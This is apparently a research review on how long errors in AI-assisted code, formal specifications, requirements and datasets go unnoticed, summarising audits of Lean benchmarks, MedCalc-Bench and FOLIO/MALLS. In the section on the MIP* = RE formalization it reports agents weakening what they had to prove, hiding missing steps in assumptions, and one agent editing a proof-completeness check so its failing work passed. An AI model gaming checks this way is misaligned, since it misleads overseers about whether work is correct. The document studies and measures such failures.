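In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. Participants had up to ten minutes for each file, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, and the researchers had added faults to it. The researchers labelled each passage as the work of an invented AI tool for some participants but not for others, so any difference in their reviews should come from the label rather than the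 code.

Participants looked longer at labelled code, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. But the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. Twenty of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. The label may have caused part of the extra time, because it included a prompt to read and highlighted the passage on screen. The researchers didn't score how many faults anyone found, so it's unknown whether the extra time helped participants catch more errors.

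*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a much larger classroom study, measured whether students repaired errors rather than whether they noticed them. It studied 917 students in an introductory programming course in Auckland. An AI assistant wrote code from the students' prompts, and whenever the code was correct, the system tried to plant a small bug in it. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after a fault caused by a poor prompt. However, the course had warned them to expect mistakes and the system showed them when tests failed, advantages that a developer reviewing a plausible pull request does not have.

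The best-known experiment on over-trust is an older one by Perry and colleagues. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Assistants have improved a great deal since then, so the difference in security may no longer hold. The misplaced confidence could easily have persisted, because people have fewer reasons to doubt better code.

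More recent evidence suggests a practical reason for over-trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a finding that developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as proof of correctness. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, about three-quarters of the solutions that passed the task's tests still had the later defect. Those tasks were unusually tricky, but the results show that passing tests can be weak evidence of correctness when whoever wrote the tests overlooked the same problem as whoever wrote the code.

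Giving human reviewers an AI-written review to start from may not help them find the most severe errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI review seems to have drawn their attention to the issues it mentioned. Teams might do better if reviewers read the code before seeing the AI's comments, though the study didn't test that.

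### Extending AI-assisted code

Later developers also find errors when they work on the code, and they should find fewer if AI-written code is harder to understand. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants, randomly assigned to the resulting versions, then extended them without AI.

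The second group took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not AI had helped to write the code they received. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference on either measure, and any benefit from AI was at most small and very uncertain. In the first group, those using AI had finished in 30.7% less time at the median. For this kind of task, then, the time saved at the start did not create extra work for the next developer.

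This is good evidence about the assistants of late 2024, which mostly completed code or answered questions while a person stayed in charge, but it predates the wide use of coding agents. When Patel, Hou and colleagues had agents write code and other agents extend it, the agents extending it usually did worse than they did on human-written code. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in both who wrote the code and who extended it.

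Borg and colleagues also measured completion time and code structure rather than how many errors the second developer noticed. A developer can quickly extend a clearly written function without realising that it leaves out a case.

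## Audits of requirements and formal specifications

Errors in requirements and formal specifications can go unnoticed for longer than errors in code, because tests and proofs based on a wrong requirement or specification still pass. Most of the evidence comes from audits, which report error rates but seldom how long the errors went undetected, because few audits trace when each error was introduced.

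### How a check inherits the error

Suppose a bank requires that a withdrawal never takes an account below zero. Someone states this in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } b \text{ and } w,\quad b-w\ge 0$$

Here $b$ is the balance and $w$ the amount withdrawn. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 30 − 50 is 0. The statement is therefore true for any $b$ and $w$, and Lean accepts a proof of it, but it doesn't rule anything out. If a customer with 30 euros withdraws 50, the program can set the balance to 0, and the bank loses 20 euros even though the program meets its specification. A test based on the same statement would also pass, because it would check only that the new balance isn't negative.

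The same rule can turn a true statement into a false one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 mathematics problems in Lean. The problem compares the set of numbers $a^2+1$ with the set of numbers $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic the first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second also contains 1, so the first lies inside the second. In the Lean version, $b^2-4b$ is 0 instead of negative when $b$ is 1, 2 or 3. The second set then starts at 5 and lies inside the first, so nobody can prove the statement as written.

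People are more likely to notice the FormalMATH error than the one in the bank's specification, because only the FormalMATH error makes every attempt at a proof fail. Lean has other rules of this kind, such as treating any number divided by zero as zero. *ProofVMM* (2026), which describes a method for auditing Lean proofs, lists them among the failures observed in practice and notes that they raise no compiler error.

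Researchers use the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that is well-formed but doesn't express what its author meant. Lean's kernel can't detect one because it only checks that a proof fits the statement.

### AI errors in requirements

Requirements in ordinary language get even less checking. For *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), Korn, Bartel and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write down the requirements that the code of two programs fulfilled. PhD students then checked these against the code and found that 7 of the 114 requirements (6.1%) weren't implemented. The rate was 10.3% (6 of 58) for a ride-hailing application that students had built, and 1.8% (1 of 56) for the desktop version of Mattermost, an established messaging program. Korn and colleagues suggest that well-maintained code is easier to describe accurately. That may be right, but with only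 seven cases the difference could easily be chance.

The 6.1% measures how often the model misdescribed the code, not how often the requirements were wrong. If a program omits refunds for customers who paid by gift card, a requirement generated from it will omit them too, and the students would have correctly marked that requirement as implemented. The omission would look deliberate to anyone who compared the program with its requirements.

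The model was much worse at identifying what the code did not do. As a control, the researchers asked it for requirements that the programs had not implemented, and the students found that the code already implemented most of them. The paper's introduction gives the share as 73.8%, but that is the recall figure from its results. The precision and recall in its tables imply that the share was 38 of 41. The model received only fragments of the code at a time, so it could easily propose something that existed elsewhere in the program.

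People also disagreed about which requirements were badly written, so an auditor often has no agreed standard to check against. Agreement between pairs of evaluators was initially only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a review settled the disagreements, 24.5% of the supposedly clean requirements contained a "smell", meaning wording that often causes trouble, such as an ambiguous phrase or several demands in one sentence.

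In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models caught problems in human-written requirements. Experts first assessed two small sets of requirements for engineered systems, including 13 for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then assessed the same requirements in repeated runs. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems the experts had identified, and wrongly flagged 11% of the cases where the experts had found none.

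If 20 of 100 judgments concern a real problem, a model with these rates finds about 9 of the problems, misses 11 and raises about 9 false alarms on the other 80 judgments. Its miss rate is much higher than its false alarm rate, but about half of its alarms are still false.

The models almost always failed to flag incorrect or unnecessary requirements. These are probably the worst ones to miss, since a team can implement an incorrect requirement exactly as written. To recognise one, a reviewer has to know what the customer needs, which may not be clear from the requirement's text. Newer models were not reliably better. Changing the models' randomness made only a modest difference, which Shefa and colleagues take as evidence of consistent weaknesses. If they are right, the same model would miss many of the same problems if it were run again.

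### Writing more of the specification down

One remedy is to state more of the requirements before a model writes code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this with 72 people who had studied requirements engineering. Each built a small Python function with ChatGPT-4o, already an old model. One task was to suggest meeting times that fit around a day's existing events. The description did not specify many details, such as whether a meeting could run past the end of the working day.

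A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer one, which also asked for edge cases, tie-breaking rules, forbidden behaviour and conditions that must always hold. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each function:

| Written specification | Mean tests failed | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
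|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | +22.8 points |
| Short template | 19.7 | +5.7 points |
| Long template | 11.4 | −22.2 points |

The long template reduced failures by 47.2%, and the short one by 8.7%. Part of the long template's gain may come from the study's design, because participants using it were asked about the same categories the researchers used to sort the hidden tests, such as edge cases and tie-breaking rules. The result was weaker in a statistical model that adjusted for the task, and was no longer significant there after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with the long template, the average function failed a third of the tests.

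The paper's introduction states that the latency of requirements defects "collapses" when a language model writes the code, because the model immediately turns a gap in the requirements into working software. This only shortens the time until the error can cause harm. The experiment didn't measure when people recognised the errors, but participants without a written specification overestimated their code by 23 points, which suggests they would have been slow to look for errors.

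### Specifications that fit the fault

A team can also have a model write a formal specification and then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the code satisfies the specification. This is risky if the model reads the code first. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models requirements, each paired with a C program that was supposed to meet it. People wrote the 1,403 programs for programming contests, and 903 of them were wrong. For each pair, the models had to write a specification for the verifier Frama-C without being told whether the program was correct.

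A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is faulty. Suppose a program is required to return the largest of three numbers, but it ignores the third and returns the larger of the first two. A faithful specification requires the result to be one of the three numbers and none of the three to be larger than the result, so the verifier rejects the program.

The researchers call a specification "misled" if the faulty program passes because the specification follows the program's mistake. In this example, it would state that the result is the larger of the first two numbers. They call it "weak" if the faulty program passes because the specification demands too little, for example only that the result is one of the three numbers. These are the results for the faulty programs, as shares of the specifications that Frama-C could read:

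| Model | Readable specifications | Misled | Weak | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 48 (9.8%) | 35 (7.1%) | 222 (45.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 27 (3.7%) | 6 (0.8%) | 235 (32.3%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 36 (7.0%) | 33 (6.4%) | 219 (42.7%) |

The remaining specifications were wrong in some other way, or the researchers couldn't classify them. GPT-5.5 had especially many unclassified ones because it wrote specifications that were too complicated for the automatic tests.

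The table shows few misled or weak specifications, but it also shows few successful verifications of correct programs. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 14.6% of the correct programs passed verification, as did 9.2% of the faulty ones. If half of a team's programs were faulty, about 39% of those that passed would be faulty. The figure would be about 33% with DeepSeek-v4-pro's specifications and 13% with GPT-5.5's. Although a pass looks like a mathematical proof, it is therefore poor evidence that a program is correct when one of the weaker models wrote the specification.

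The simplest faulty programs passed verification most often, because verification usually failed on complicated ones for other reasons. Among faulty programs with no branches or loops, 29 of 72 passed verification against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications.

The count of faulty programs that passed is reliable, since each had failed its contest's tests. The split between misled and weak is less certain, because the researchers made it automatically by running test cases, and their method agreed only moderately with human judgment. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.

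The models first reasoned about the requirement on its own, then revised the specification using the verifier's feedback. This raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 676 to 799 out of 2,709, but didn't consistently reduce the number of misled and weak ones. A verifier's feedback is ambiguous when the program may be wrong, because a model can get rid of the verification failure by changing the specification to match the fault.

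Hiding the code would prevent the model from copying the code's mistakes, but the share of correct programs that passed verification fell from 18.5% to 9.3% when the models saw only the requirement and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type). A team could instead write down the most important properties before showing the model the code, then let the model add only the technical details that the verifier needs.

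### Errors in statements that people wrote

People make many errors in formal specifications too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. The audit used Claude Opus 4.6 and found 80 of the 161 references faulty. Agents based on two other models flagged nearly all the same entries, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

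More than half of the faulty references contained mistakes in writing Lean rather than misunderstandings of the task. Fifteen used "and" where they needed "if... then". For example, a specification might state that the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest element, when the author meant that *if* the list is not empty, the result is its largest element. No program can satisfy the first version when given an empty list.

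Claude's own specifications for the same tasks seemed much better. It reported errors in 10 of them in its first run and in 2 in a run with more guidance. Claude made these judgments itself, although the researchers inspected them. The model wrote its specifications from the English description and, unlike in the study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, had no faulty program to copy.

Expert review reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote Lean statements of 50 theorems from papers in a leading mathematics journal, without attempting the proofs. Mathematicians reviewed every statement, and then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited them. The AI audits revealed formalization mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. In another 7 cases, they revealed that the published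 theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. The remaining 32 had no mathematically significant problem.

So human review had missed a mistake in at least 22% of the statements. The researchers fixed the mistakes before releasing the set in August 2026. By 2 October, AI systems had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements, and no one had found another misformalization. These results are reassuring, but a proof shows only that a statement is true, and a true statement can still be weaker than the one in the paper.

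### Counting corrections

FormalConjectures is a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, many of them unsolved. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes for misformalizations against 3,604 statements as of 2 October 2026, or one fix for every 7 statements. The collection's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 291 fixes and 7,559 statements, or one fix for every 26. The 7,559 statements include thousands of simple tests and supporting statements.

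Neither ratio is an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and undiscovered errors aren't counted. A check of 100 statements from the collection gives a better estimate: 14 didn't match their source, which the paper treats as a minimum. Seven had minor changes in meaning, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than they should have been.

These figures can't show whether people or AI tools make more errors. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, while most recent submissions involve AI tools, and the paper doesn't report separate error rates. Recent statements have also had less time for anyone to find their errors.

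The collection's maintainers do not change a published version, even to correct known errors, so that researchers can compare AI systems on the same problems. They make corrections only in the next version, so anyone using an older version is still working with statements known to be wrong.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five Lean benchmarks, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems. The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, many of which may be harmless. For 398 findings, the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate of a real defect. Half of these arose because 199 entries in one benchmark used axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so a solver could simply cite them.

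The total also counts some errors more than once, because several of the 13 versions are copies of the same benchmark. The paper notes that language models draft most benchmarks of this kind, but it doesn't compare the error rates of statements written by people and by AI.

Even a careful audit can leave errors behind. Other researchers checked the 2022 benchmark miniF2F in detail by hand and released a corrected version in 2025. The automatic checkers still certified eight defects in each of that version's two sets of statements. The corrections may have introduced some of these defects.

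### Which errors a proof attempt exposes

Trying to prove a program correct can reveal a bad specification, but mainly when the specification requires something impossible. Sosso and colleagues found that such attempts exposed only about half of CLEVER's faulty reference specifications. For 34 of the faulty specifications, Claude wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the specification as written. This happened more often when the error had weakened the specification. The proof in the bank example also succeeds because the specification requires nothing.

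A failed proof attempt doesn't reliably show whether a statement is false or just hard to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, then gave both versions to two AI provers. The provers solved none of the originals and only two or three of the corrected ones.

Stronger provers should make such errors easier to notice. FormalConjectures regularly runs AI provers on its statements, and a proof or disproof that comes too easily often means that the statement is wrong. The best-known case is problem 124 from a catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that nobody had noticed the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof. The collection had been public since May 2025 and the proof appeared by early December, so the statement had been public for at most about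 seven months. *Formal Conjectures* gives a different account of the error, saying that the statement had an unintended extra condition, which the proof didn't use.

Comparing two independent specifications seems to work better for finding errors than trying to prove one. Agents found most of the errors in CLEVER by comparing the reference specification with one that another agent had written from the English description. A disagreement between the two shows where to look, which neither a successful nor a failed proof reliably does. It doesn't show which specification is wrong, and for 13 tasks both readings were defensible.

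AI auditors can raise many false alarms when they compare a formal statement directly with its source. On 92 problems with known labels, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. This is the opposite of how models performed on ordinary requirements, perhaps because each prompt described one type of error and gave examples of it. *Fyan* (2026) tested a stricter audit on 300 statements that its researchers had re-verified. The audit missed 46 inconsistent statements, and in every case the model had noticed a difference but classed it as an acceptable change of wording or form. An auditor could therefore catch more errors by also reading the differences that the model dismissed.

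Checking against worked examples takes less work. Just over a third of the statements in FormalConjectures are simple tests and supporting results, most of them proved, that help show the definitions behave as intended. In the bank example, a single test requiring the program to refuse a withdrawal of 50 from a balance of 30 would expose the error. Whoever writes the test must derive it from the original requirement rather than from the Lean statement.

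### How long the errors lasted

A few of these errors can be dated. The seven journal papers with missing assumptions had contained their errors since publication. One is from 2020, so its error had been public for about six years by the time of the audit. Another, from 2021, omits the condition that a quantity $\ell$ must be at least 2. Its theorem bounds a positive number by an expression containing the logarithm of $\ell$. If $\ell$ is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the theorem implies that a positive number is at most zero.

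These ages overstate the latency if earlier readers noticed the omissions and didn't report them. That is likely, because specialists would take the missing conditions for granted. Browning and colleagues call the omissions essentially trivial, so they probably did little harm. The 11 mistakes in the Lean statements were younger. The researchers wrote all 50 statements over ten months, so most of the mistakes were probably less than a year old when the AI audits found them.

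The only study here that measured latency directly is by Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*. Their agents took 63 days to prove a theorem from quantum complexity theory, and wrote all 126,367 lines of the Lean library. The researchers documented how the agents sometimes made a hard step easy by changing what they had to prove:

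| Error | Introduced (2026) | Recognised | Latency | Age at correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equality that was true by definition | 27 March | 25 April | 29 days | 35–36 days |
| An approximation in an unrelated space | 9 April | 9 April | Under a day | Under a day |
| A lemma that assumed its own conclusion, inside a named bundle of assumptions | 9 April | 10 May | 31 days | 32 days |
| The same assumption, written out in full | 18 April | 18 April | 0 days | 5 days |

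In the first case, the original paper proves that two formulas for an operator agree, but an agent had defined the operator by the second formula, which left nothing to prove. Lean accepted all of these statements. In both cases with almost no latency, the project merged the change even though reviewers had already flagged the problem. The two versions of the assumed conclusion suggest that presentation also affects latency, since reviewers saw the problem immediately when the assumption was stated openly but took a month to report it when the assumption was hidden behind a name.

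During those weeks the project looked nearly finished because agents had moved missing steps into assumptions. On 29 April, 114 of the 283 statements that the project needed were still incomplete, but only one "sorry", the word Lean programmers use to mark an unfinished proof, remained. When the researchers restored the intended statements in May, the number of markers rose to ten.

The researchers later ran their final checker on old versions of the project. It flagged one statement in the version from 22 March and 63 by 6 May. All the flagged statements were gone on 11 May, the day the checker became compulsory, so none can have lasted much more than 50 days. The checker looks for suspicious names, so some of the 63 may not have been errors.

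These latencies are probably much shorter than usual, because the researchers chose a few well-documented cases, the project took only two months, and reviewers and bots left more than 21,000 comments and reports on it. Agents can also interfere with the checks. On 20 May, an agent whose work had failed a check for unfinished proofs edited the check so that the work would pass. An audit caught this 14 minutes later, before the edit reached the main version of the project.

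## Audits of datasets

A wrong label in a dataset rarely causes a visible failure. Faulty code may crash, and a false statement in a formal theorem benchmark cannot be proved, but a model trained on a wrong label learns it like any other label. If a test label is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer, and the lower score looks like a weakness of the model.

Language models now produce many of these labels. Researchers use the models to extract values from documents, sort texts into categories, or write question-and-answer pairs. The aim is usually to avoid reading every record by hand, so people tend to check only a sample, or only whether the output has a valid format.

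### A clinical benchmark built with GPT-4

*MedCalc-Bench*, released in June 2024, tests whether language models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, describe how its creators produced the answers. GPT-3.5 matched notes from published case reports to 55 popular medical calculators. GPT-4 then extracted the values each calculator needed, and the creators' scripts computed the result. This gave 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items. The creators reviewed the test items by hand.

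One note describes a man with dangerously acidic blood, and the question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure used to find the cause. The uncorrected gap is his sodium minus his chloride and bicarbonate, or 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The usual correction adds 2.5 for every unit by which albumin, a blood protein, falls below 4. The note gives no albumin value, but GPT-4 recorded the man's hemoglobin, 17.1, as his albumin. The stored answer follows from that:

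$$30+2.5\times(4-17.1)=-2.75$$

No one can calculate the corrected gap from this note, but a model that answered so would get no credit.

Ye and colleagues audited the test items in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked each stored answer against the note, the extracted values and the scoring rule. It did this five times per item. At least four of the five runs found a clinically significant error in 279 of the 1,047 items (26.6%).
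2. The same model calculated each answer afresh, again five times, without seeing the stored one. The runs agreed closely enough to give a new label for 887 items. In 220 of these the new label differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model concluded that the note didn't allow an answer. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.
3. Three physicians each recalculated a share of 50 disputed items without seeing either label. The old labels agreed with theirs in 10 cases and the new ones in 37.

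Repeating a check removes random slips, but all the runs used the same model and would share any misunderstanding of a scoring rule, so the similar results of the first two steps are limited evidence. The physicians' check is better evidence, though only one physician saw each item. If the old label was wrong in 80% of all 286 disputed items, as it was in the 50, about 229 test items (22%) had wrong labels. There may be more errors among the 160 items on which Gemini's runs disagreed.

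GPT-4 did not cause all of these errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports more than 20 fixes to the calculators' code, including corrections to a misspelling of "liver disease" and a conversion that multiplied where it should have divided. Such a mistake can affect every label that calculator produces. Some fixes replaced an outdated medical formula with its successor, so the old label may have been right when the formula was current.

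### What the wrong labels did

In February 2026 Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 items. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original labels, 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the revised labels. Some of that difference may arise because another language model produced most of the revised labels, and models may resolve ambiguous notes in similar ways.

The study also measured how the labels affected training. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were trained by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 items. One was rewarded for matching the original labels, and the other for matching Gemini's recalculated labels. Before training, the model agreed with the physicians on 28% of the 50 disputed items. After training, the copy trained on the original labels agreed on 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recalculated labels agreed on 51.9%.

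A developer who saw only the first copy would have had no reason to suspect the labels, since training on them had improved the model. But the 13.5-point gap is larger than the labels would cause on typical items, because the researchers chose the 50 test items from those where the two sets of labels disagreed most. Across all 887 items the gap was 8.7 points, though that comparison favours the second copy because the answer key also came mostly from Gemini. On three other sets of medical questions the gap was about one point. The published margin of error for the 13.5 points (10.6 to 16.6) seems too narrow, since it appears to reflect variation between saved versions of each model and not the small number of test items. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the second copy did better under all nine combinations of training settings that the researchers tried.

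### FOLIO and MALLS

The datasets FOLIO and MALLS allow a rough comparison of human-written and model-written labels. Both pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every bird has wings". For *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), computer science students and researchers wrote the sentences and formulas, which took 980 hours including several rounds of checking. For *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Natural Language*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write both the sentences and the formulas in MALLS. They rejected formulas that had invalid grammar or shared too few words with the sentence, but didn't rigorously check meaning. They called the labels "silver" and advised using them only for training. A later version set aside 1,000 pairs as a test set that people had reportedly checked.

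Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, reviewed FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 pairs of the MALLS test set:

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the formulas | People | GPT-4 |
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% |
| – invalid syntax | 10.5% | 3% |
| – valid syntax, wrong meaning | 32.0% | 39% |
| Ambiguous sentence | 17.8% | 51% |

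One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities". GPT-4's formula reverses the condition, so every relaxing vacation must include beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The formula still passes a grammar check and uses all the right words.

The nearly equal error rates are misleading because a MALLS item is always one sentence, while some FOLIO items are longer. Of the 275 FOLIO items, 73 are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole story count as wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that the 275 items contain about 640 sentences. If each faulty item had a single wrong sentence, the error rate per sentence would be 117 out of 640, or 18%. Even if all 73 stories were faulty, with two wrong sentences each, the rate would be only about 30%. GPT-4's error rate per sentence was therefore probably higher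 than people's, perhaps twice as high.

The model's authorship may not explain all of that gap, since MALLS sentences are longer and more often ambiguous. But people had supposedly checked the MALLS pairs in the sample, so the unchecked pairs could be worse. GPT-4's errors were also harder to spot, because about 93% of its wrong formulas had valid syntax, compared with 75% of FOLIO's.

Correcting the datasets raised the measured accuracy of three language models by 11 to 23 points. But the models also received a corrected list of the symbols to use, so some of the gain may come from clearer questions.

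### Release, first reports and correction

The time from a dataset's release to its audit can be much longer than the detection latency of its errors, because users may notice errors without anyone correcting them:

| Dataset | Released | Earliest report found here | Published audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | September 2022 | May 2023 (8 months) | June 2026 (45 months) |
| MALLS | May 2023 | September 2025 (28 months) | June 2026 (37 months) |
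| MedCalc-Bench | June 2024 | November 2025 (17 months) | December 2025 (18 months) |

Yang and colleagues mentioned in May 2023 that they had removed duplicates and invalid formulas from FOLIO. In October 2023, *LINC* (2023), which describes a system for logical reasoning, listed 22 faulty examples among the 204 in FOLIO's validation set. Four had unbalanced parentheses, ten had different numbers of premises and formulas, and eight had formulas that didn't lead to the stated answer. These errors therefore went undetected for at most 13 months, and much of the time after that was the delay in fixing them.

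A program could detect all three kinds of error in that list. Most of the errors that Brunello and colleagues found were formulas with valid syntax but the wrong meaning, and many of these probably went unnoticed for far longer. Unless such an error changed the answer, someone could find it only by rereading the sentence.

MALLS's creators warned about "silver" labels, which shows that they expected errors but not that they had recognised any particular one. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) identifies a recurring mistake in sentences such as "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin" and says its researchers planned to correct the dataset.

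The November 2025 date for MedCalc-Bench refers to the creators' first updates and to an earlier clinician review, cited by Ye and colleagues, that recommended removing 10.3% of the test items. Ye and colleagues had finished their own audit by October, so they recognised many of the errors within 16 months of release. All these figures exclude errors that nobody has found yet.

Meanwhile, other research used the faulty data. Yang and colleagues put FOLIO examples in their first prompts to GPT-4, then replaced them with pairs that GPT-4 had written, so a mistake in an early example could have influenced later ones. They trained a model, LogicLLaMA, on the result and tested it on FOLIO. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) still used 204 validation examples two years after *LINC* had reported 22 as faulty, although FOLIO's creators may have repaired some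 by then. In May 2026, a month before the correction, *FOL2NS* described a new training dataset built from FOLIO.

A model doesn't necessarily repeat every error in its training data. The researchers who noticed the pineapple mistake trained their own model on MALLS, and it translated the sentence correctly. Correct examples of similar sentences may outweigh a few wrong ones, but not if most of the similar examples contain the same error.

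Within about a year, at least six other studies had used MedCalc-Bench, some of them to train models. MedHELM, a widely used collection of medical tests, later included it too. Anthropic reported MedCalc-Bench scores when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores, their results suggested that Anthropic had used the original version, although corrected versions had been available for two months. Users have a reason to keep using an old version, because their scores stay comparable with published ones. Ye and colleagues estimated that one update replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations.

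### When a model has memorised the errors

A common way to look for wrong labels is to train a model on the data and see where its predictions disagree with the labels. This works only early in training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on photographs with known shares of wrong labels. The table shows the share of labels that each method counted as wrong after two and 40 passes through the data:

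| True share wrong | Source of the errors | Disagreement, 2 passes | Disagreement, 40 passes | Label-swap audit, 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | People | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 16.5% | People | 17.7% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| 20.3% | Random changes | 22.0% | 0.2% | 19.4% |
| 39.4% | People | 39.5% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| 58.4% | Random changes | 61.0% | 1.9% | 54.8% |

After 40 passes the model had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, so its predictions agreed with them. A second common signal, based on how closely an image's internal features resemble those of its labelled class, gave values between 0.4% and 5.9%. A vote among the most similar images did better but always counted fewer than half of the errors.

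The label-swap audit uses the gradient, the list of changes to the model's parameters that would make it fit a label better. Once the model has memorised a label, the gradient becomes tiny, but its pattern can still show that the image doesn't belong with its class. The audit therefore divides out the size:

$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\|g_i(y)\|_1}$$

Here $g_i(y)$ is the gradient for image $i$ with label $y$, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Gradients of (6, 3, 1) and (0.006, 0.003, 0.001) both become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

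For a cat labeled "dog", the audit compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It picks the closest class other than "dog", say "cat", and recalculates the pattern as if "cat" were the label. It then measures how much closer each pattern is to the average for its own label than to any other average. If this margin is larger for "cat", the audit flags the original label.

On average, at least 93% of the flags in the main image datasets were correct, so the audit gives a useful minimum for the number of wrong labels. Retraining without the flagged images improved accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across 22 noisy settings. The method is also practical for sensitive records, because the owner can run the calculation and give an auditor only a few numbers per example.

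The table also shows that random errors were easier to find than human ones. The audit's count was about 95% of the true number for random errors, but only 54% to 73% for human errors, which more often confuse similar classes. Li and colleagues did not test labels made by language models. Errors in those labels could be even harder to find, because a model that makes the same mistake throughout a class would also distort the average that the audit uses for comparison. The method also needs a fixed set of classes, so it wouldn't apply directly to MedCalc-Bench's numerical answers.

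A team that still has an early version of its model can avoid much of this difficulty. After two passes, plain disagreement was within three percentage points of the true share in all five cases.

### Using AI to audit labels

Language models can also check labels directly. Brunello and colleagues had a model judge each formula and propose a correction, then simulated a person reviewing the items, starting with the most suspect. The FOLIO dataset reached 90% accuracy after the simulated reviewer had checked 20% of the items, and the MALLS dataset after 5%. Reviewing the original data in random order would have required checking 76% of the items.

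Those savings depend on accepting many of the model's corrections unread. MALLS began with 58% of its formulas correct, so a person who fixed 5% of all the formulas could raise that share to at most 63%. The simulation also assumed a reviewer who never makes mistakes.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) used language models both to label data and to check existing labels. They had seven models classify records of laboratory tests in PubChem, a public chemistry database, for example by whether a test used cells or whole organisms. The models' majority answer matched the label from ChEMBL, another database, in about 96% of 1,097 records. Of the 43 disagreements, 29 also had a label from BARD, a smaller collection that scientists from the original experiments had reviewed. The majority answer matched BARD's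 label in 17 of those 29.

A senior curator examined 17 of the 43 records. The curator agreed with the models immediately in six cases and after seeing their evidence in another six, and found their answer plausible in four more. The curator first labeled one yeast test cell-based, as its title did, then changed the label because the official definition counts single-celled organisms as organisms. In the remaining case, the models correctly noted that the malaria parasite is a single-celled organism but still labeled the test cell-based.

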